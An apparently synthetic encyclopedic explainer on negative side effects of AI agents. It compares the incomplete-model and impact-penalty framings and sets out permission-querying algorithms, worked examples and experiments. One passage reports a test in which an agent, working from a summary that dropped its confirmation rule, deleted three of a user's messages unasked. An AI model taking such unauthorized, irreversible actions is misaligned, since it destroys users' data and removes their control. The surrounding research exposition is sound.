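# Side Effects of AI Agents: Gaps in the Agent's Model or Large Changes to the World

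## What counts as a side effect under each view

In AI research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes beyond what its task called for. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that handles someone's email. A side effect is negative if the people affected do not want it. Researchers explain negative side effects in two main ways. In the incomplete-model framing, they trace side effects to something missing from the agent's model of its surroundings and try to supply it by asking people questions or collecting their feedback. In the impact-regularization framing, they treat side effects as large changes to the world and give the agent a general penalty for causing change. In machine learning, "regularization" means adding a penalty that discourages extreme solutions.

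One simple case counts as a side effect under both views. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. The robot takes the shortest route, which crosses a rug, and the box leaves the rug dirty.

Both groups of researchers describe such a robot with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, and researchers usually break it into features, such as the position of the box or whether the rug is clean. Actions are the moves open to the robot. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. For example, a push north normally moves the box one square north, but occasionally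 the wheels slip. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the route over the rug takes six steps, the route around it takes ten, and each step subtracts one point. The totals are −6 and −10, so the optimal policy crosses the rug. The robot has planned correctly. If a dirty rug subtracted five more points, crossing would total −11 and going around would be optimal. The two views differ on where that five-point penalty should come from.

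### Effects that the model leaves out

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects of an agent's actions" that occur in addition to the intended effects when the agent operates in the open world. On this view, the five points reflect a preference the user already has, which is to avoid the dirt. The designer left them out because they were thinking about travel time, so the remedy is to get them from the user.

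Their formal version has two functions. The first, $N(\zeta, E)$, gives the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions, in the environment $E$. The second, a penalty function, measures how bad that trajectory is and depends on the user's tolerance, $\theta$. Two households with the same robot and the same rug can therefore have different penalties, and measuring the rug will not reveal which penalty applies. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their methods to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, do not stop the agent from finishing its task, and appear immediately after the action.

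The word "unmodeled" changes what counts as a side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an earlier survey by the same three researchers (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, *AI Magazine*, 2021), defines negative side effects as undesired effects in addition to the intended ones. If the designer does include the five points but the detour takes fifteen steps, the robot still crosses the rug. The dirt is then a negative side effect under the survey's definition, but not under a strict reading of the 2022 definition, because the model contains it.

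Misaligned systems, whose objectives conflict with human values, are more likely to produce negative side effects, but Saisubramanian and colleagues hold in their survey that side effects can occur even when the objective matches the user's goals. In their example, seagulls standing in a Boston street stopped self-driving cars. The cars were programmed not to run into obstacles, as any passenger would want, but they lacked the knowledge that a car can edge forward, startle the birds and drive on, which developers later added.

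### Change as a stand-in for harm

The impact view starts from an example similar to the rug. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that knocks over a vase of water in its path while moving a box across a room. They attribute this to the objective function, the formula that the agent maximizes. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but nobody can list everything the robot might damage, from electrical sockets to walls. Amodei and colleagues argue that this failure would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

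"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues for a general remedy on two grounds. First, side effects are similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting. Second, side effects are likely to be bad on average, because they move the world away from a status quo that may reflect what people prefer. It therefore seems natural to penalize "change to the environment" itself, and the paper calls such a penalty an impact regularizer.

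Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, restate the argument in terms of reward. They split the reward a designer really wants into a task part, $R^{\text{task}}$, and an environment part, $R^{\text{env}}$. For the box-pushing robot, the task part covers quick delivery, and the environment part covers the rug, the vase, the walls and anything else the robot should leave alone whatever its job. Designers find the task part comparatively easy to specify because it describes what they are building the robot to do. They are much more likely to make mistakes in the environment part because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong.

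What makes a shortcut possible is an observation by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People have been acting in the room for a long time and have already arranged it to suit themselves. Most of the environment part then amounts to leaving things as they are, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty on large changes is a "coarse approximation" of it. In their general form the agent receives

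$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote down and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. The baseline $b_t$ is the state used for comparison, often the one that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ says how far apart the two states are, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the difference counts. If a dirty rug counts as a deviation of 1 and $\lambda$ is 5, the robot loses five points for crossing. The number is the same as before, but this time nobody had to mention rugs. (The better-known deviation measures count lost options instead of altered features.)

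Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect if a robot carrying boxes could have walked around it, but breaking eggs is not a side effect for a robot making an omelette, because it has to break them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, rely on the size of the penalty relative to the reward to separate these cases. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for a finished omelette.

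The definitions give the same result for the original rug but different results when the case changes. If the rug runs from wall to wall, the robot can't make the delivery without dirtying it, so under Krakovna's definition the dirt is not a side effect, just as the broken eggs are not. The survey classes the dirt as an unavoidable negative side effect and leaves the user to decide how much is acceptable. If the owner is about to throw the rug away, nobody minds the dirt, so there is no negative side effect, but a penalty on change still applies to the robot. Shah and colleagues themselves object that impact penalties also apply to effects that people want.

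The Boston seagull case also counts as a side effect under only one of the two views. Lindner and colleagues discuss only side effects that would persist if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. The rug case qualifies because the optimal policy for speed alone still crosses the rug. The seagull case does not, because an optimal policy for reaching the destination without a collision would edge forward and let the birds fly off. So the claim that side effects can arise under a well-matched objective depends partly on how broadly one defines the term. Such failures are real, though, and no correction to the reward would fix them.

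### Three things a model can lack

"Incomplete model" has more than one meaning in this literature. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, state that their agent knows the complete MDP, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, cite that work as a response to incomplete models. Both can be right because a model that correctly predicts what will happen can still lack information about what people will accept.

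Zhang and colleagues' agent has a carpet in its state description and predicts that walking on the carpet will dirty it, but it has no information about whether the user minds. Zhang and colleagues sort features into free features, which the agent may change, locked features, which it must not change, and unknown features, which the user has told it nothing about. The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a query about whether the agent may change it.

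Current software agents can develop the same gap. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports on agents that continue working from a summary of their earlier instructions. In one test, the original instructions told the agent not to alter, send, archive or delete any message until the user had confirmed. The summary omitted that sentence, and the agent deleted three messages. It could still represent messages and deletions, but it had lost the information about what it was allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues' agent would have held back without that information, whereas this one went ahead. The default also varied between systems. In another test, two models working from the same shortened summary acted differently at the final step.

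In the box-pushing case of 2022, by contrast, the robot lacks a penalty. Its state may record that the box is on the rug, but nothing in its model links this to harm. The survey gives the example of a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable. Such an agent has no list of doubtful features to ask about, so it has to learn from feedback on its actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that it can do so only if its state representation is rich enough. A variable for being on the rug is enough, even without one for dirt, because the agent can associate the user's disapproval with the circumstances that cause the dirt.

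A model can also lack the relevant feature. A robot whose state records only positions could learn that certain squares bring complaints, but it would have to relearn which ones whenever someone moved the rug, because it cannot represent what the squares had in common. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, separates known unknowns, which are uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture at all. A carpet of uncertain status is a known unknown, while a rug missing from the state description is an unknown unknown. Such gaps can also affect the view that treats side effects as large changes. Amodei and colleagues warn that a penalty on change may be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state, which determines whether an environment with a spinning fan counts as constant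 or always changing.

### The frame problem and its relatives

More careful designers would leave fewer gaps, but they would still leave some. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty, which became known as the frame problem, in programs that reason about actions by logic. Such a program needs rules for what each action changes and for what it leaves alone. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a robot that drops an object. The program cannot conclude that the object's colour stays the same unless it has an axiom for this. With a hundred actions and a hundred properties there are ten thousand pairs to consider, and in most of them the action does not change the property.

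The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying everything in the environment that an action *will* not change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares it to the problem of avoiding unnecessary side effects, which requires the designer of a reward function to consider everything that the agent *should* not change. Shah and colleagues accordingly use the name "frame properties" for the part of a reward function that specifies what not to do.

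Two further problems from classical AI explain why the model stays incomplete. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. In Dietterich's example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and there is no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action, and the dirty rug is one that the designer left out.

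Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could build it, because a more complex model needs far more training data to reach the same error rate. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein study a related case, in which designers deliberately leave some possible outcomes out of a planner's model so that it runs faster. In their example, a robot on a sidewalk slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A planner that ignores sliding saves computing time, but the robot may have to work out a new plan while standing in the road.

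Nobody can list every effect an agent should avoid, and the two framings handle this differently. The incomplete-model framing adds effects to the list as users or experience reveal them. A penalty on change covers them all at once with the same default, "leave it alone", which resembles the systematic procedure logicians wanted for generating the missing axioms in the frame problem. This appeals to designers because, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) puts it, a general solution would let them state what the agent should do without also stating what it should not.

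### Seven properties of side effects

The survey sorts negative side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples below come from it.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car splashes pedestrians (significant); it misses a construction worker's hand signals (safety-critical) |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall, which someone can repaint; a broken vase |
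| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirt on rugs, common where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall on 20 percent of the occasions when it slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | A robot detects a scratch, or has no sensor that could |
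| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The dirty rug does not stop the delivery |

These properties help show which method suits which case. Learning from feedback puts the task first and tolerates some harm along the way, so Saisubramanian and colleagues rule it out for safety-critical effects. The field as a whole is limited in terms of exclusivity, since most of the research deals with side effects that don't interfere with the task, which are also harder to spot at design time.

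### Who developed the two views

Machine-learning researchers concerned with AI safety developed the impact view. The 2016 paper came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Lindner and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein then proposed in 2017 to measure an agent's impact against a world in which it does nothing. In 2018, Krakovna's group at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, a measure of how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli generalized the idea into attainable utility preservation, which is based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. In 2021, Lindner and his co-authors, at research institutes in Switzerland, wrote a critical review of this work.

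Research on the incomplete-model view comes mainly from planning and multi-agent systems. Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan presented the querying method at the 2017 workshop "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" and published it in 2018 with his Michigan colleagues Shun Zhang and Edmund Durfee. In their 2020 sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent keeps asking until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The work on feedback began at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft Research. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced the learned penalty and slack, a cap on how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid harm. The 2022 journal article extended that work, and *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent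 Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applied it to teams of agents.

The two communities were always connected. The 2016 paper inspired Zhang and colleagues' test environment, with its carpet, boxes and doors, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein took the term "negative side effects" from it.

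## Asking the user which features may be changed

An agent may predict its effects correctly but have no information about which ones the user minds. Zhang and colleagues' agent works out which unknown features could ever affect its plans and asks the user about a few of them. They reject asking about every unknown feature before the agent acts because that would be too tedious for the user.

In their running example, an agent starts in the corner of a building and has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The building contains a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors, of which d1 is open and d2 and d3 are closed. The agent has four main routes, from quickest to slowest:

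1. Cross the carpet, which gets dirty.
2. Go through d1, move b1 out of the way and open d2.
3. Go through d1, move b2 out of the way and open d2.
4. Go through d1, walk around all the boxes and open d2.

The task implies that the agent may change its own position and the switch, so these features are free. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown. A box might hold something fragile, and an open door might let the cat out.

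### The best policy without asking

Zhang and colleagues call a policy "safely optimal" if it has the highest expected reward of all the policies that never reach a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The agent finds this policy with a linear program, a type of optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. The variables are occupancy measures. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, where each visit counts for less the later it comes, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to push a box on its third step and at no other time. The occupancy of that push is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent has only a 50 percent chance of getting there, the occupancy is 0.405. The program is

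$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ in } S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?}.$$

The objective multiplies each reward $r(s,a)$ by the occupancy of that state and action, and the sum is the expected total reward. The first constraint keeps the occupancies consistent with the transition probabilities $T$. The agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, and $\delta(s',s_0)$ adds one arrival for the initial state. The last constraint keeps the agent out of the states in $S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?}$ by setting their occupancy to zero. These are the states in which at least one locked feature (in $\Phi_L$) or unknown feature (in $\Phi_?$) has changed. To turn the solution into a policy, the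 agent divides each action's occupancy in a state by the total occupancy of that state.

The rule covers every state the agent passes through, so the agent can't open a door if it doesn't know whether the user allows that, even if it closes the door afterward. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension with "revertible" features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end.

### Finding the features that matter

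The agent does not need to ask about every unknown feature. Box b3 and door d3 never block a good route, so the agent would leave them alone even with permission to change them. An unknown feature is relevant if, under some combination of permissions, the agent's best policy would change it. Zhang and colleagues call the best policy for a given combination a dominating policy.

The obvious way to find the relevant features is to solve the linear program once for every combination. The example has seven unknown features, which gives 128 combinations. The DomPolicies algorithm avoids most of this work. It first assumes that every unknown feature is free, finds the best policy and notes which unknown features that policy changes. It then locks some of the features noted so far, solves the program again and adds any new features to the list. It stops when the list no longer grows and it has dealt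 with every subset of it. In the switch example, it solves the program five times:

| Features locked | Best route | Unknown features changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Through d2, moving b1 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Through d2, moving b2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | No route | None |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Through d2, around the boxes | d2 |

The relevant features are therefore the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. The algorithm does the calculation for only five of their 16 subsets and prunes the other 11. It relies on the fact that the best policy remains the best when the agent locks additional features that the policy does not change. The route over the carpet is still the best if the agent locks any combination of b1, b2 and d2, so seven subsets that leave out the carpet need no calculation. If the agent has no route with the carpet and d2 locked, locking a box as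 well won't create one, so the algorithm prunes three more subsets. It also prunes the subset of the carpet and b2, because the route that moves b1 is still available.

Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy. For any set $L$ of locked features, the algorithm finds the best policy when only the part of $L$ on its list is locked. That policy doesn't change the rest of $L$, since otherwise those features would be on the list too. It is therefore also the best policy when all of $L$ is locked.

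### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the agent asks about the carpet and d2 and learns that it may open the door but not dirty the carpet. It can now reach the switch safely, but only by the slowest of the four routes. Being allowed to move a box would save time, and the agent has to decide whether the time saved is worth another question. Zhang and colleagues study a version of this problem in which the agent already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once to ask about $k$ features. The user says whether the agent may change each one.

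The value of a query depends on which features are really changeable. If the agent asks about the set $\Phi_q$ and the features in $\Phi_c$ are changeable, it may afterwards change only those in both sets. Let $u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)$ be the value of its best safe policy at that point. The pairwise maximum regret of asking $\Phi_q$ instead of another query $\Phi_{q'}$ is the most the agent could lose by its choice:

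$$PMR(\Phi_q,\Phi_{q'}) = \max_{\Phi_c \subseteq \Phi_?} \big(u(\Phi_{q'},\Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)\big).$$

The maximum regret $MR(\Phi_q)$ is the largest such loss against any other query of the same size. The agent asks the query with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret query.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier had earlier used minimax regret to choose questions about rewards. In the experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), minimax regret produced policies with much lower true regret than maximin, a rule that picks the option with the best worst-case value. Maximin would not work for questions about permissions, because the worst case is always that the user permits nothing, which leaves the agent with the safe policy it already had, whatever it asks.

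Zhang and colleagues' slides illustrate the choice with a numerical example involving three carpets. The best route crosses carpets c1 and c2 and loses no points. A route that crosses c1 but goes around c2 loses 1 point, a separate route over c3 loses 10, and the only route that avoids all the carpets loses 20. The agent may ask about two carpets.

Chain of Adversaries, a greedy rule that Zhang and colleagues adapted from work by Viappiani and Boutilier, starts with an empty query. It finds the policy that would improve most on what the agent can already do and adds to the query the features that this policy changes. Here the route over c1 and c2 gives the largest improvement, from −20 to 0, so the agent asks about those two features. The table shows the worst case for each possible query.

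| Query | Worst case | Value after the best other query | Value after this query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | Only c3 is free | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| c1 and c3 | Only c1 and c2 are free | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| c2 and c3 | Only c1 and c2 are free | 0 | −20 | 20 |

The minimax-regret query is c1 and c3. Once the agent has permission for c1, permission for c2 saves it only one more point. Asking about c3 instead gives the agent an alternative worth 10 points if the user refuses c1. The greedy rule does not produce this query because it is based only on the best case for the route already picked.

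Comparing every query with every other one under every combination of permissions would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MMRQ-k, takes three shortcuts. First, it calculates maximum regret from the dominating policies it has already found. An imaginary adversary trying to maximize the agent's regret only has to pick one of these policies and suppose that the user permits exactly the changes it makes. Second, the algorithm starts with one query and adds further features only when the adversary's policy would change them. If there are $n$ routes in order of preference, each over a different carpet, and $k$ is 2, the algorithm never has to consider more than the first three carpets. Third, it skips any query that covers no more of an adversary's policy than a query it has already evaluated. These shortcuts don't change the answer, but how much time they save depends on the layout.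 In another of the paper's examples, the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

### The navigation experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner and has to turn off a switch in the top-right corner, moving north, east or northeast. Ten carpets lie on random squares outside the left column and top row, so there is always a safe path. The robot has no information about which carpets it may dirty, but it can ask one query before it moves. Entering a carpeted square carries no penalty, while entering any other square carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally prefers carpets. The researchers ran 1,500 trials, which differed only in where the carpets lay.

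They compared MMRQ-k with five alternatives: a brute-force search through all queries about relevant features, the greedy rule, random queries about relevant features, random queries about any unknown features, and no query at all. They scored each query by normalized regret,

$$\frac{MR(\Phi_q) - MR(\Phi_q^{\text{best}})}{MR(\Phi_q^{\text{empty}}) - MR(\Phi_q^{\text{best}})},$$

so that a minimax-regret query scores 0 and a query that reveals nothing useful scores 1.

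MMRQ-k matched the brute-force search in every case and took much less time than it did as $k$ grew. The greedy rule was faster still and often found the best query when $k$ was small, but it did worse as $k$ increased. When $k$ came close to the number of unknown features, all the methods found good queries because there was little left to choose. The gap between MMRQ-k and the other methods was widest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant.

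MMRQ-k's score of 0 confirms that the algorithm works as proved, but it is not evidence that minimax regret is the right goal. In a second test, which is more relevant to that question, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user permits each change with probability $p$ and measured average regret instead of worst-case regret. MMRQ-k still outperformed the greedy rule except at extreme values of $p$. When $p$ was very low, asking rarely helped, and when it was close to 1, the greedy rule did about as well. The three-carpet case follows the same pattern. If each carpet is free with probability $p$, independently of the others, asking about c1 and c3 gives the better average result when $p$ is below 10/11 (about 0.91). Above that, it is better to ask about c1 and c2, as the greedy rule does. All of these users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well people answer such questions.

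### Asking until a safe policy turns up

The 2018 method assumes that the agent has a safe way to finish its task. In the switch example it has none, because every route changes something unknown. Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. They constrain the linear program so that the robot must reach its goal, since otherwise it could stay safe by standing still. They also assume that the robot has a probability for each unknown feature being free. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

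In their example, the robot can reach the switch by two routes. One crosses feature A and then B, and the other crosses A and then C. The robot has found a safe policy once it has permission to change every feature on one route. It has proved that no safe policy exists once it has found a locked feature on every route, which happens if A is locked or if both B and C are.

To treat the two outcomes alike, Zhang and colleagues also list the smallest groups of features that would close every route if all the features in the group were locked. They call each group an irreducible infeasible set, a term from linear programming. Here the groups are {A} and {B, C}. A safe policy exists if every group contains at least one free feature, and none exists if every route contains at least one locked feature. Each condition is a set-cover problem, in which a solver looks for a few items that include at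 least one from every set in a collection. An ordinary solver can pick any items it needs, but the robot can only choose which features to ask about, and the user's answers determine whether they are free or locked.

Suppose A is free with probability 0.5 and B and C with probability 0.6 each. A simple rule is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about whichever of its features is most likely to be free. Under this rule, the robot starts with B or C and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with A takes 1.7, because half the time the answer ends the search at once.

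Zhang and colleagues' set-cover heuristic finds the better order. It gives each feature $\phi$ the score

$$h_{SC}(\phi) = p_F(\phi)\,\frac{\text{groups containing } \phi}{\text{groups left}} + p_L(\phi)\,\frac{\text{routes containing } \phi}{\text{routes left}},$$

where $p_F$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that the feature is free and locked. Feature A scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while B and C each score 0.5, so the robot asks about A first. After each answer it updates both lists and scores the remaining features again. This approach has some theoretical support. The progress that the robot can expect from asking about a feature never increases as other answers come in, and for problems with this property a greedy choice is provably close to optimal. The guarantee applies only if the robot knows in advance which outcome it will reach, however, so Zhang and colleagues have none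 for the combined score.

The heuristic can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If A is free with probability 0.9 and B and C with probability 0.1 each, it still starts with A and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second heuristic, the inverse coverage ratio, estimates how many questions remain for each outcome and weights each estimate by the outcome's probability. It starts with B, because the answers will probably show that no safe policy exists, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

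Zhang and colleagues tested both heuristics on a 6 × 6 grid with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, running 200 trials per setting. Both came close to the optimal number of questions and beat the simpler rules. With 14 carpets, calculating the optimal question took about 41 seconds, far longer than either heuristic. The inverse coverage ratio needed slightly fewer questions than the set-cover heuristic but slightly more computation. Some simpler rules did as well under narrower conditions. For example, a rule aimed only at establishing that a safe policy exists did well when most permissions were likely. The researchers also tried a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where they stopped the search for routes and groups after five seconds. The inverse coverage ratio again came closest to the fewest possible questions.

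### A strict limit on impact

Zhang and colleagues contrast their work with the proposal by Amodei and colleagues to penalize all side effects, because their agent can talk to the user. But until the user answers, their agent applies a stricter version of that penalty. It compares each state with the initial state and allows no change to a feature that isn't free. In the general formula for impact penalties, this means using the initial state as the baseline and an infinite penalty weight $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues also mention a heavy penalty on unsafe states as another way to enforce the rule. The method therefore fits both framings, since the questions fill gaps in the agent's model and a general restriction on change protects everything the agent has not yet asked about.

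Other researchers started from penalizing impact and arrived at similar combinations. In *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018), Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout, proposed an impact measure that permits a short list of effects and penalizes all others. He suggested that if the penalty on an effect was blocking many otherwise good plans, the agent could ask a person to add that effect to the list. In 100 random grid worlds, his agent caused no side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a softer form of locking for robots that learn skills for controlling particular variables, such as the position of a tool. It penalizes side effects, which it defines as the expected number of other variables that differ between the start and the end of the skill.

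With a finite penalty, an agent will accept a small change for a large enough reward, but Zhang and colleagues' agent won't accept one for any reward. In the three-carpet case, an agent that cannot ask takes the route that loses 20 points, and it would do the same if that route lost 20,000. This protects a user who cares a great deal about the carpet but is worse for one who doesn't care at all.

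Developers of current software agents have adopted similar defaults. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that does not treat missing context as permission. If the agent needs a reason before it can cancel an order, it asks for one, but the customer's answer does not authorize the cancellation. The customer has to confirm the exact action separately, and each confirmation covers one use. These confirmations are narrower than Zhang and colleagues' permissions, which let the agent change a feature any number of times. *OverAct* (2026) tests versions of the idea as written instructions to a language model. One lists the only tools the model may use, and another tells it to ask a clarifying question if the request is ambiguous. A model can disregard such an instruction, whereas a planner that solves the linear program cannot return a policy that breaks the constraint.

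### Limits of the method

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves the linear program for every subset of the relevant features, so ten relevant features could require 1,024 programs and twenty could require more than a million. Each program is itself intractable when the MDP is large. Approximating DomPolicies or MMRQ-k can waste a question but cannot cause a side effect, because they only choose what to ask. The agent calculates the policy it will follow separately, with every unknown feature still locked. Approximating that policy calculation would not carry the same guarantee.

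In an early outside assessment, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) called the 2018 method reasonably efficient but noted that it applies only to environments with discrete states. He also doubted that the human feedback would scale. The method also covers only effects that appear as features in the state description.

Both papers assume that permissions are independent, so the agent can't use an answer about one feature to infer anything about another. In a real building, someone who doesn't want b1 moved probably feels the same about b2, but the agent would have to ask about each. Permissions can also depend on one another. For example, a user might let interior doors stay open as long as the exterior door is closed. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are certain to have the same status. They also show that their algorithms can handle revertible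 doors, but finer conditions greatly increase the number of policies to compute. The 2020 paper also assumes that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them.

The safety guarantee depends on truthful answers. A single "yes" permanently marks a feature as free to change, and the agent makes no allowance for a user who misunderstood the question or cannot judge the plan behind it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) suggests that doubtful answers matter. In its simulations, a system that learned a user's preferences from noisy answers about features came closer to the true preferences when users could reply "I don't know" than when they answered every question (0.8 versus 0.6 on a measure of closeness). The result applies only partly here, because that system learned how much users valued features, not what they permitted. Zhang and colleagues' agent could easily handle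 "I don't know" by leaving the feature locked, but its users are not given that option.

The method also cannot handle tasks in which some harm is unavoidable. If every route would change a locked feature, the 2020 robot stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. Stopping is sensible when the alternative is breaking a priceless vase, but the robot also stops to avoid leaving a faint mark on a carpet, because a feature is either locked or free and has no degree of importance. An owner with a wall-to-wall rug might accept one dirty patch in return for a delivery, but not a dozen. They would have to either lock the rug, which ends the task, or free it, which puts no limit on the mess the robot can make.

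## Learning the missing penalty from feedback

A robot can learn how bad each dirty patch is instead of asking whether the rug is locked or free. In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed that it learn a numerical penalty from feedback after it starts work. Their agent starts with a model that covers everything its task requires but nothing about side effects. It treats all its actions as harmless until the feedback shows otherwise.

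The agent first collects data about which actions cause harm, either from a person or by exploring. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and plans again using the learned penalty. If the owner complains about rug squares in one corner of the room, the robot predicts the same penalty for rug squares elsewhere and looks for a route that avoids them.

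### Ranking the task above its side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the penalty separate from the task reward and rank the two by priority. Subtracting the penalty from the reward would be simplest, but the reward may be measured in minutes and the penalty in cleaning costs, so the designer would have to work out by trial and error how to convert one into the other. Keeping them separate also leaves the original task reward unchanged when the agent learns about a new side effect.

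They use a lexicographic MDP, which ranks objectives the way a dictionary ranks letters. The second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. Their version is

$$M = \langle S, A, T, [R_1, R_N], o_1 \succ o_2, \delta \rangle.$$

The states $S$, actions $A$ and transition probabilities $T$ come from the agent's original model. $R_1$ is the task reward and $R_N$ is the learned penalty. $o_1 \succ o_2$ means that the agent optimizes its task before it minimizes side effects. The slack $\delta$ is the maximum expected task reward that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of zero, the robot could avoid the rug only if a clean route were just as fast. The route over the rug takes six steps and the route around it takes ten, so the robot needs a slack of 4 to go around.

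To plan, the agent first solves the MDP for the task alone. This gives it $Q_1(s,a)$, the expected task reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterward. In each state it then keeps only the actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

$$A_2(s) = \{a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\delta.$$

This is the restricted action set. Using only these actions, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

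The formula for $\eta$ guarantees that the agent stays within its slack. Even if it gave up $\eta$ at every step forever, its total discounted loss would be $\eta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 and a slack of 4, the agent may lose up to 0.2 points per step.

The guarantee makes the rule stricter than the slack alone would require. A detour usually loses most of its points in one or two steps. When the robot steps sideways to go around the rug, that one step can lose more than a point, so the rule forbids it even though the whole detour loses no more than 4. An agent that applies the rule exactly therefore needs a $\delta$ larger than the detour's total loss.

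### Finding the smallest sufficient slack

Users may not know how much slack to allow. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest total loss at which the agent can avoid side effects altogether:

1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and record the expected reward from the start state.
2. Disable every action that has any chance of causing a side effect.
3. Solve the task again. If the agent can still finish, the slack is the absolute difference between the two rewards. If it can't, the slack is infinite.

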